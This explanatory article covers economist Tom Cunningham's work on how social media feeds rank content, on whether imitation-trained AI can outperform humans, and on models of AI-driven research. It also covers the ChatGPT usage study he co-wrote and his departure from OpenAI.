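# Tom Cunningham on the economics of AI and his departure from OpenAI

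## His career, and his work on how platforms rank content (to 2023)

Tom Cunningham is an economist who writes about the economic effects of AI and earlier wrote about how social media companies choose what their users see. Since 2025 he has worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. He came there from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. His résumé describes him as one of the most senior data scientists at OpenAI, Twitter and Meta, and he designed and interpreted experiments at Twitter and Meta. The report of the congressional investigation into the riot of January 6, 2021 quoted him at length.

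Cunningham finished a philosophy degree at Otago University in New Zealand in 1998 and worked for some years as a programmer and manager before studying economics at the London School of Economics, where he completed his doctorate in 2012. After postdoctoral posts at Harvard and Tel Aviv, he was an assistant professor at the Institute for International Economic Studies in Stockholm from 2013 to 2015. He then worked as a research scientist at Facebook (now Meta) until 2020 and joined Twitter in 2021. He resigned from Twitter in November 2022, according to the Integrity Institute's *Resident Fellow* page, and spent part of 2023 at that institute, a nonprofit for people who work on the safety of online platforms. OpenAI hired him as a data scientist the same year. He moved to its economic research team in 2024 and left in 2025. A press report linked his departure to worries that the team's work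 was drifting toward advocacy. He works at METR on how to measure and model AI ability.

### How a feed scores a post

Most of his public writing on platforms dates from 2023, between his jobs at Twitter and OpenAI. It is about how platforms rank posts.

A site such as YouTube holds far more items than any user could look at, so its software ranks them in stages. A fast, rough model cuts the pool down to a shortlist. A slower one scores each item on the shortlist by the value of showing it to this user at this moment, and the feed shows the highest scores first. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes the formula behind that score, the "value model", as mainly a weighted sum of predicted probabilities. The software estimates how likely the user is to click, like, comment or share, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results,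 a method called engagement-based ranking. A platform can also include non-engagement signals in the sum, each with its own weight. These are evidence of an item's worth that does not come from clicks and reactions, such as survey answers or quality ratings.

Suppose a platform gives a click a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5, and has two posts to place. One has a teasing headline that hides what the story is about. The other is a plain report on the town budget. Human raters have scored both for quality on a scale from 0 to 1. (All the numbers are invented.)

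| | Chance of click | Chance of comment | Quality | Score, engagement only | Score, quality weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing headline | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Budget report | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The teaser scores 0.15 higher than the budget report on engagement. The budget report scores 0.6 higher on quality, so any quality weight above 0.25 (0.15 divided by 0.6) puts it first. With the budget report on top, the top slot gets 20 clicks per hundred views instead of 30, and 3 comments instead of 4. Whether a company should accept that loss depends on how much the clicks were worth to it.

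### Engagement, retention and quality

In *Ranking by Engagement* (April 2023), Cunningham argues that clicks matter to a company's leaders chiefly as a means to retention, or keeping users coming back. When platforms compare engagement-ranked feeds with "chronological" ones, which put the newest posts first, users with ranked feeds return more often and stay longer, which is the business case for ranking by engagement. Individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, but in his account the leadership would give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in retention. The Knight-Georgetown Institute similarly notes that many companies tie employees' performance measures to engagement, which pushes design toward it even where long-term value to users lies elsewhere. Writers with long experience of the industry go further in a Lawfare article, disputing the common assumption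 that companies simply tune their algorithms for engagement at their users' expense.

The posts that draw the most reactions are often low-quality ones, such as clickbait, spam, scams or misinformation, and people who see a lot of them eventually use the platform less. A company can therefore raise retention by ranking these posts lower, and here its commercial interest roughly coincides with the user's interest.

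What Cunningham calls sensitive content (nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech) tends to attract and keep users. When platforms ask users about it directly, they often respond more favourably than the platform hoped. A company that ranks it lower therefore loses some retention. It may still want to do so because advertisers, regulators, journalists and its own employees object to the material, though some of them will also object if it openly judges political speech. Cunningham says that platforms therefore target sensitive content indirectly, through other measures that happen to correlate with it, and justify the result by appeal to retention or user preferences.

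In an appendix, Cunningham treats each observation as a covariance, a measure of how far two properties of posts rise and fall together, and derives a set of Pareto frontiers from the covariances. A Pareto frontier is the set of points at which a platform can gain more of one thing only by giving up some of another. In the example above, raising the quality weight step by step from zero moves the feed along such a frontier. If engaging posts were usually good posts, the platform would lose almost no engagement in the first steps, because ranking by engagement and ranking by quality would put nearly the same posts at the top. The more negative the covariance, the more engagement the platform loses for the same gain in quality.

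### The workshop with platform practitioners

The essay rests heavily on what Cunningham had seen inside companies. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) tried to give similar claims stronger support. The organizers drafted 20 propositions from public information and personal experience, then spent eight hours revising them with a group of 18, looking for consensus. The participants came from seven major platforms, three universities and one institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. The team then attached the public evidence it could find to each proposition. A version appeared in 2025 through the New York Academy of Sciences as *Ranking by Engagement and Non-Engagement Signals*.

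There is strong evidence that ranking content by predicted engagement increases retention. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a semi-chronological feed, and over three months their time on the platform fell by 20% and 10% respectively. Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users on the ordinary feed. These comparisons don't cleanly isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the ordinary feed also ranks posts on many other factors and the chronological feeds usually keep some quality filters.

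Platforms that want retention can't rank on it directly, because nobody knows the right weights. A company would need many large, long experiments to learn them. It could also try to learn them from ordinary usage data, but it would have to separate the effect of the posts from differences between the people who saw them, and Cunningham and colleagues report no agreed way to do that. Participants did share some rules of thumb, including that actions requiring effort or intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, are more closely associated with retention than a passing like. YouTube's experience fits this. In 2012 it stopped maximizing clicks alone and began to count watch time, which lowered clicks at first but raised retention in the long run.

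The measured effect of ranking by quality depends on how long the experiment runs. Facebook took most quality terms out of the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was rising relative to the comparison group. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature using tests of one or two weeks, which would have favoured the wrong choice in both cases.

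Surveys are the other main non-engagement signal. Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) describes asking people whether a post was worth their time and moving similar posts up or down in response. Few users see such a question, so platforms train models to predict how the rest would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys of individual posts. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which is weak. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts and cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but the team knew of no clear public evidence for that. Wording matters a great deal, and the paper supports the essay's remark about indirect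 methods, since a platform can try out questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial demotion.

Ranking changes have much less visible effects on people's wider lives. Even big changes usually moved measures such as well-being and political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The paper does not conclude that platforms have no such effects, because an experiment on individual viewers cannot detect a ranking rule's effects on publishers, or its effects when applied to everyone at once.

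The paper reports a consensus of insiders, and outsiders cannot check the many statements it attributes to "one platform" or "several participants". Participants who spent a day discussing non-engagement signals probably favored them already, and their employers may benefit from the message. MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets* reports that Leif Sigerson, a Pinterest data scientist and co-author of the paper, promoted its ideas in a blog post written with a member of the company's policy staff. Much of the public evidence also comes from a single company, through leaked Facebook documents. Still, hardly anyone outside the platforms has run a ranking experiment for two years.

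*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) is one check from outside the platforms. Researchers surveyed 806 Twitter users about individual tweets, without the company's help, and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked for them. This fits poorly with Cunningham's claim that people often like sensitive content, although he calls the platforms' own results mixed, and political tweets are only part of what he means by sensitive.

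### Whether the objective is the problem

In AI research, "alignment" is the problem of getting a system to pursue what people want when its designers can only specify something measurable. Cunningham and his co-authors do not use the word in the workshop paper, but they distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to "maximize" something: company-wide goals such as daily users and revenue, team goals that run for six to twelve months, the results of short launch tests, and the weights inside the ranking formula. Success at one level may not carry over to the next. For example, ranking some Facebook users' feeds without quality terms was a success at one month but a failure at two years. An Integrity Institute newsletter, *LA-Bound. AI In The News. What Next?*, explicitly compares alignment with platform ranking, likening both to tweaking "a complex system that no one fully understands"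 using partial metrics.

Two large studies found more low-quality content in chronological feeds than in engagement-ranked ones, which is a serious objection to blaming engagement-based ranking for low quality. Chronological ranking in 2020 raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and by 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher for users with the chronological feed.

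Cunningham and colleagues reply that the ranking in both studies also included quality terms. Switching to chronological order therefore both removed the engagement predictions and weakened the defences against bad content, so the comparison can't show which change did the damage. This seems right, but it only answers the counterexample and doesn't prove the original claim. Two other findings are better evidence for that claim. An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, in which the same people judged tweets from both kinds of feed, found that Twitter's algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side. However, hostility and untrustworthiness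 are different faults, and a ranking rule could easily make one worse and the other better.

### Moderation when both sides have AI

In June 2023 Cunningham published an essay on how AI would affect content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules. He predicted that AI would favour platforms when human judgment determines whether a post breaks the rules, and favour people trying to evade the rules when the answer depends on facts outside the post.

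Hate speech is an example of the first kind. Whether a post is hateful depends on how people read it, so a model that reads as people do can catch it, and an attacker who disguises the post well enough to fool the model has probably lost the human audience too. A fake photograph is different, because even a skilled viewer can't tell from a convincing picture alone whether a building is on fire, and AI makes such pictures easier to produce. In *How Generative AI Makes Content Moderation Both Harder and Easier*, Dhamani and Engler cite an image of an explosion near the Pentagon that verified Twitter accounts shared in May 2023, causing a brief dip in the stock market. They also describe how AI can help moderators. OpenAI had GPT-4, its 2023 language model, label posts according to a written policy, and the people who wrote the policy then looked at where the model disagreed with them.

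Companies' later actions give the first half of the prediction some support. RMIT's *The Repost* reported in July 2026 that TikTok planned to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety, as it adopted newer technology, and that Meta meant to rely less on outside moderation firms and more on advanced AI systems. Companies would be unlikely to do this if they thought the models were hopeless at moderation. But staffing plans are weak evidence about accuracy, because a firm may accept more mistakes in return for lower costs, and TikTok may be sending some of the work to contractors. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* reports that Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, and his research partner Samidh Chakrabarti found serious drawbacks, as well as great potential, in using off-the-shelf language models as moderators.

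The job cuts have no bearing on the other half, which concerns fakes that no reader can detect from the post alone. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), who studied how Reddit's volunteer moderators cope with AI-generated posts, warn that the technology could make coordinated disinformation cheaper, more effective and more personal. They agree with Cunningham about the direction, but they describe only what attackers could do. A proper test would require counting how often attackers get through.

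## Can an AI that imitates people beat them? The 2023 essay and what followed

Cunningham's forecast for content moderation relied on models that read posts the way people do. A few months later, in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023), he asked whether a system trained to predict what people would say can answer better than they do. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, learned mostly by this method, called imitation learning, and had caught up with people on many tests. If imitators could not exceed human ability, progress should have slowed at about that point. Cunningham found little written on the question, and derived five mechanisms by which an imitator could outperform the people it learned from.

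### The five mechanisms

The simplest reason is noise in people's answers. If three people guess a distance of 100 metres as 80, 100 and 126, they are wrong by about 15 metres on average, but the average of their guesses is wrong by only 2. A model that consistently gives the typical answer gets this benefit on every question.

Specialization works because people tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the likely answer to a question will therefore sound like a hydrologist on water, an entomologist on insects, and an astrologer on astrology. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them.

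Interpolation means combining what different people know into an answer that none of them could give. Cunningham's example is translation between two languages when no one speaks both, though he knew of no confirmed case.

Priors are a learner's initial assumptions about what patterns to expect in the data. A model trained on astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, but the wording of the prompt would matter. If asked where Venus will be on June 16, the model would imitate an astronomer's answer, including any mistakes. If given the opening words of an observation log for that date, it would predict the observation itself. Cunningham's best real evidence came from research going back to the 1950s, in which simple statistical formulas, not LLMs, beat experts at clinical judgments based on a few cues.

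The last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use in making judgments but cannot state. Many people can recognize a persuasive speech, but few can write one. A model that has learned to predict their reactions contains this knowledge, and a program can use the model to search for the text that would score highest. In two experiments that Cunningham cites, researchers trained models on people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time in one experiment and about 80% in the other. He doubts that the comparison was fair, because the raters used explicit criteria and the human writers may have had different aims.

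### What counts as superhuman

Cunningham defines four grades of "superhuman", each comparing the model's average squared error over a set of questions with a different human standard:

- weak: the average of the individual people's errors
- medium: the error of the people's averaged answer
- strong: the error of the single best person
- super-strong: the error left after choosing, for each question separately, the person who answered it best

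The medium and strong grades have no fixed order, since a crowd's average can be better or worse than its best member. A model can easily reach the weak, medium and strong grades by reducing noise and combining specialists' knowledge. The super-strong grade requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge, and on some tasks it is impossible by definition. For example, a sentence means what readers take it to mean, so no model can understand it better than all of them.

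### The linear model, with numbers

In the formal version, a question is a row of attributes, each either 1 or −1. The answer is a sum of hidden weights, with each weight added or subtracted according to the sign of its attribute. Suppose the weights are 3, 1 and 2. (The weights are invented; the questions are Cunningham's.)

Person A has seen the question (1, 1, 1), with the answer 6, and (1, −1, 1), with the answer 4. The difference of 2 is twice the second weight, so A knows that the second weight is 1. A knows only that the other two add up to 5. Person B has seen (1, 1, 1), with the answer 6, and (1, 1, −1), with the answer 2, so B knows that the third weight is 2 and that the other two add up to 4.

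Now somebody asks (1, −1, −1). The right answer is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, but neither person can be sure of it. Under Cunningham's assumptions about priors, each splits the unexplained total evenly between the two weights they don't know. A believes the weights are 2.5, 1 and 2.5 and guesses −1. B believes they are 2, 2 and 2 and guesses −2. A model trained on both records learns the second and third weights, gets the first by subtraction, and answers 0.

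Imitation does worse when people write outside their expertise. Cunningham conjectures that if A and B wrote down answers to every possible question, including guesses, the model would learn the average of their beliefs, which here is 2.25, 1.5 and 2.25.

| Question | Truth | A | B | Model trained on what they saw | Model trained on all their guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
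| (1, −1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1.5 |

The model trained on guesses misses one question that A can answer and one that B can answer. Its squared errors total 3.5, compared with 2 for A and 8 for B, so it is superhuman in the weak sense but not in the strong one. The model trained only on what A and B saw is super-strong. Cunningham concludes that LLMs work as well as they do because people mostly write about what they know. A model also does worse if people record only part of what they have seen.

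The same arithmetic can describe tacit knowledge if the attributes are features of an advertisement and the answer is its persuasiveness. A copywriter who judges finished advertisements perfectly, but wrongly believes that the second feature puts people off, will write the advertisement (1, −1, 1), which scores 4. A model that has learned from the copywriter's judgments can try all eight combinations and find the one that scores 6.

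The example is much simpler than reality, with only three weights and no noise. Real questions have a vast number of attributes, and Cunningham notes that most kinds of model generalize badly from such data. Still, the example proves that imitation is not limited in principle to the level of the best individual.

In 2023 Cunningham thought the evidence was unclear on whether any of this had happened. Many tests used human labels as the right answers, so a model that correctly identified something the labellers had missed would be marked wrong. He suggested testing image recognition on new photographs of known objects, or on blurred copies of old ones, so that the correct answers would not depend on a labeller. In other areas, models were still level with people or behind them. The best score on a standard set of hard mathematics problems was 84%, against 90% for a three-time gold medalist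 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Six papers on persuasive writing found no clear advantage for AI. In 2026 he still thought that models trained on human judgment rarely exceed human expertise, with some exceptions that researchers study as "transcendence".

### Training on checked outcomes

Computers beat the best players at backgammon, chess and Go, but much of that success came from programs that learned from the results of games against themselves, rather than by imitating people. By 2026 AI companies were training LLMs in a similar way. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result (such as whether a proof is valid or how fast some code runs), and training reinforces whatever worked. Human ability then doesn't limit what the model can learn, as long as somebody can check the answer.

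*Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) uses this change to draw an economic distinction between LLMs that share existing knowledge and LLMs that create new knowledge. Cunningham's knowledge-sharing model, which dates from September 2025, treats an LLM as cheap access to answers that someone already knows. It implies that people will use LLMs most when they are new to their jobs or outside their own field (a lawyer with a medical question, for example), and more for popular programming languages than for obscure ones. It also implies that the first query on a problem is worth far more than the tenth, because the first already gives roughly what an expert would say. Knowledge-creating LLMs are not limited to what experts already know, so using billions of tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process) on one problem can be worthwhile if the solution is widely useful.

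He illustrates the economics with recipes for producing a single good. Whoever has the best recipe hires everyone else and pays them what they could earn with the second-best. Suppose there are eleven people, the best recipe yields 2 units per worker, and the second-best yields 1. Total output is 22 units, and the owner makes a profit of 1 unit on each of ten hired workers, or 10 in total. If an LLM gives everyone the best recipe, output stays at 22 and the profit disappears. If it instead improves the owner's recipe to 4 units per worker, output rises to 44 and profit to 30.

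Cunningham infers that companies will want to keep new knowledge exclusive, using it themselves or licensing it to partners, instead of selling the model that discovered it to anyone who wants it. He also suggests, half seriously, that most practical problems reduce to a few dozen deep ones. Labs would then spend heavily on those and solve everyday problems cheaply. Both ideas are sketches, and he calls the economic model a promissory note. The mathematical proofs that AI companies published later in 2026 are a poor test of whether companies will keep knowledge exclusive, because keeping a theorem in pure mathematics secret brings little profit.

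### The apple-picking model

If models can create knowledge, it matters how long they can keep doing it. In April 2026, Cunningham and Manish Shetty, a colleague at METR, published *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which addresses this question for AI research itself. It treats possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. AI agents, meaning models that work through a task on their own, pick quickly and cheaply but reach only up to a certain height. People are slower but can reach every apple.

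Let λ be the share of apples within the agents' reach, H and A the money spent on humans and agents, and h and a the rates at which each finds apples. Then

apples left = λ · e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) · e^(−hH)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

If λ = 0.4 and agents pick ten times as fast per dollar as people (a = 1, h = 0.1), spending the first dollar on agents gets many more apples picked. But agents soon run short of low apples. After about 1.8 units of spending, when a third of the tree has been picked, another dollar is worth the same on agents or people, and all further spending should go to people. With a budget of 10 units, agents alone would pick 40% of the apples, people alone 63%, and the best split 71%.

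Each new generation of agents therefore produces a jump, after which returns fall and human effort resumes at its old proportional rate until a stronger model arrives. Economists' usual models of AI research instead imply a lasting acceleration, because AI either makes researchers more productive or replaces them outright. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, a second agent is also worth much less than the first because it looks for the same improvements. They put the reach of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, so the calibration is loose.

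Their evidence came largely from efforts to speed up the training of small language models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by roughly 11%. In a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun, entrants had cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Entrants credited AI in four recent records, and the two that Cunningham and Shetty describe gained about 1% each from routine programming techniques. A new training method devised by people had gained 21%. The mathematician Terence Tao similarly described AI as good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" in a long list.

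The outlook changes if agents improve AI research, because their gains then extend the reach of the next generation, as if the apples made the picker taller. Progress sustains itself without people if the newly reachable part of the tree holds enough apples to raise the following generation by even more, and it stalls if the apples thin out higher up. Cunningham and Shetty offer this extension as a proof of concept and do not estimate which case holds.

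### Counting discoveries in August 2026

In August 2026 Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for signs of acceleration in public records of discovery. They asked only whether the overall rate had changed, regardless of whether people or AI made the discoveries. AI agents collected the data, and Cunningham and Rush warned that it probably still contained some errors.

The rise was sharpest in software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit. For four widely used products or suppliers, far more were reported in part of 2026 than in all of 2025.

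| | 2025, full year | 2026 to date | Of these, linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to June 24) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to August 5) | 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to August 4) | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to August 11) | 26 |

AI is explicitly credited with only a small part of the increase for Firefox and Microsoft. The people who find flaws may not mention using AI, or they may be looking harder. The more serious categories generally grew less. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used also grew much more slowly. One database recorded a 10% rise in the first half of the year, compared with 45% for all reported flaws. Attackers often exploit flaws months or years after disclosure, so the gap may close.

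Cunningham and Rush thought mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly papers in combinatorics on the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI had helped to resolve a total of three problems from five established lists of open problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra.

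Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in optimization on seven long-running measures. Stockfish, a chess program, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, gained 0.6% in its 2025 release after 13% the year before. The nanoGPT speedrun had five AI contributions by then, which accounted for a fairly small share of its progress. The results puzzled Cunningham and Rush, because a research team had reported in January that a simple AI method set new records on several optimization problems at trivial cost. They suggested that labs might be keeping their best improvements secret, that the problems might be harder for LLMs, or that nobody had spent as much on them as on finding vulnerabilities.

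### What has happened since

One of the seven measures was the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and the exponent is the lowest power of n that any method can achieve. In August the record was about 2.371, and six improvements since 2010, all made by people, had lowered it by only 0.0024 in total.

OpenAI lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2, a drop about fifty times as large as those six together. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how several human researchers then re-proved and extended the result. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) added a written explanation within the month. On November 24 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better,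 with the exponent formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That proof puts the exponent at exactly 9/4, though many researchers had expected 2.

The change in mathematics is larger still. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sharply limits how far the number of primes below any given point can differ from a known estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of them had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

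In August, only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the best-known modern list of open problems in mathematics, had been solved. The list also includes the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof. "Likely acceleration" is now much too weak a description of what is happening in mathematics.

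These results don't refute the apple-picking model. Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as whatever an agent can reach, and the model allows stronger agents to reach higher, so no discovery, however deep, could count against this part of the theory. But their estimate of the agents' reach, a week or a month of professional work, is no longer believable for mathematics, where AI has settled questions that experts had worked on for decades.

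The model's prediction about timing is easier to test, and the evidence is mixed. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays Quanta Magazine's comparison of two ways of working. OpenAI published 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, which looks very much like a stronger picker clearing a newly reachable branch. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, repeatedly guiding it with expert knowledge. By his account, which MoveTheNeedle.news summarizes in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The model doesn't cover this kind of partnership, because people and agents pick separately in its equation and Cunningham and Shetty deliberately leave out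 the ways AI speeds up human work.

Matrix multiplication follows the predicted sequence only partway. Agents moved ahead of people, who then resumed work and showed, among other things, that OpenAI's type of argument could not get below 9/4. OpenAI then released its proof that no method can go below 9/4, which would leave no further improvement for people or AI to find.

The model was built for AI research, though, and these theorems are limited evidence of how far agents can go there. As Maier points out, the new exponent won't make practical computing faster. It also leaves the other six optimization measures unchanged. A computer can check a finished proof with certainty and little computation, but the value of a change to how a large model learns may become clear only in a long, expensive training run. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expected agents to find that part of AI research relatively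 hard to improve.

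## The ChatGPT usage study and his departure from OpenAI (2023–2025)

When Cunningham switched from data science to economics at OpenAI in mid-2024, the company's economists belonged to AGI Readiness, a group led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The group advised on how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. On October 22, 2024, OpenAI (2024) named Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, a Duke University business professor who had worked in the Biden White House, as its first chief economist. Brundage announced his resignation the next day. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that OpenAI was disbanding AGI Readiness and that Chatterji would take over the economists.

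The move probably brought them closer to global affairs, the department responsible for policy and government relations, where Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative, was vice president. OpenAI filed its announcement of Chatterji's appointment under "Global Affairs" but did not say whom he would report to. It gave the same label to the February 2026 report that launched Signals, its regular series of usage statistics (OpenAI 2026), and OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* credited the series to the Global Affairs Team. More recent pages credit the Economic Research Team, and OpenAI's *Economist*, a 2026 job advertisement, lists a post on that team under Finance. These labels are weak evidence of who reports to whom.

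OpenAI's description of the work also changed. In a job advertisement for a "Researcher, Economic Impacts", which seems to predate the move, OpenAI called AGI "a potential source of economic disruption". The announcement of Chatterji's appointment was mostly about growth, jobs and spreading the benefits of AI, though it also mentioned preparing for the challenges.

### How a model read the messages

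In September 2025 the team published its best-known work, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which described who used the chatbot and for what, up to July of that year. It appeared as working paper 34255 of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Six of the seven authors held positions at OpenAI. The seventh, David Deming, was an economist at Harvard, whose ethics board approved the study.

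The authors wanted to learn what people used ChatGPT for without reading anyone's conversations. They took one message from each of a random sample of conversations, more than 1.1 million according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Software first removed names and other identifying details. A language model then read each message, with up to ten earlier ones for context, and answered a fixed set of questions about it. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which applies this method to public data, reprints the question about work, with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a message that is probably for work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as one that probably isn't. The model had no information about the user's job, so it judged from the text alone.

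The team checked the labels against human judgments of messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. Thoughtful Technologist objects in *How People Use ChatGPT* that this test used only 149 conversations and that the human judges often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored 0.46 on the topic of a conversation and only 0.13 on the quality of the interaction.

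A large sample does not correct for mislabelled messages. If the model labelled 10% of work messages as personal and 10% of personal messages as work, a true fall in the share of work messages from 47% to 27% would be measured as a fall from about 48% to 32%. The levels would be wrong, but a trend of this size would still be visible as long as the error rate stayed the same. The broad trends in the paper are therefore more reliable than small differences between categories.

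The researchers also wanted to compare occupations, which ChatGPT accounts don't record. They used a "data clean room", a secure system held by an outside vendor, according to D3, a Harvard research institute. It let them link usage to employment records and get back totals for groups of users, but not individual records. They withheld results for groups that were too small.

### What people used ChatGPT for

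In July 2025, 700 million people, about 10% of the world's adults, were sending 18 billion messages a week, according to figures National Review quotes from the paper. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages. Early users were mostly men, but by June 2025 people with typically feminine names sent 52% of the messages from users whose names the researchers could classify, up from 37% in January 2024.

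Work made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing total. The paper's growth rates and shares imply roughly these daily volumes:

| | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work messages | 0.2 billion | 0.7 billion | 3.4 times |
| Other messages | 0.24 billion | 1.9 billion | 8 times |
| Share not about work | 53% | 73% | |

The number of work messages more than tripled even as their share of all ChatGPT messages fell, so the falling share doesn't show that ChatGPT was becoming less important at work. The shift toward non-work use came only partly from new users with different interests. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes within groups of users who had signed up at the same time, as they found more personal uses for the chatbot.

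Three topics accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Practical guidance, such as tutoring or advice on how to do something, made up about 28%, writing another 28%, and seeking information 21%. In more than half of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text they had supplied. Computer programming made up only 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, although both had received much public attention. The programming figure is low partly because many programmers use tools outside the sample.

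The authors also sorted messages by intent. "Asking" messages seek information or advice, "doing" messages request a finished product such as an email or a piece of code, and "expressing" messages do neither. Overall, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Asking and doing had about equal shares in mid-2024, but asking grew faster and reached 52% a year later. Among work messages, doing was the most common at 56%, mostly requests for help with writing.

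The study also matched work messages to a US government list of job activities. Making decisions and solving problems ranked first or second in every occupational group with enough data, even sales and education. This fits Cunningham's knowledge-sharing model, but the study did not test whether users lacked the knowledge or wanted to save time.

### What the data leave out

Chatterji and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT provides economic value through "decision support". They inferred this from the kinds of messages people send, because they had no measure of what users produced. An accountant who saves an hour by asking ChatGPT about a tax return and one who loses an hour to a wrong answer could send messages that look identical in the data. To measure the effect on productivity, a researcher would need to compare the output of similar workers with and without the tool.

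Effects on wages and jobs are even harder to measure from usage data. If a company stops hiring translators because its managers now use ChatGPT, the data would include the managers' messages but might not include the translators. The study also covered only personal plans, so it left out the business accounts that firms might use to reorganize their work.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a continuing series. *Signals individual data* (2026) extends it to September 2026 and still lists Cunningham as an author, a year after he left. The number of users has passed 1 billion. Images and other multimedia reached 7.8% of messages after the release of a new image generator in April 2026, and people over 35 send a growing share of messages in most countries. Business and technical uses matter most for forecasts about jobs, but the series probably understates them, as OpenAI acknowledges,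 because it still excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent.

Comparisons between the series and the original paper need care because OpenAI changed how it samples. For the paper, it picked conversations at random and then a message from each, while for Signals it picks messages directly. Suppose nine people each ask one question, and a tenth asks ChatGPT nine times in one conversation to revise a letter. Sampling by conversation would yield, on average, nine questions for every request to do something, while sampling by message would yield equal numbers.

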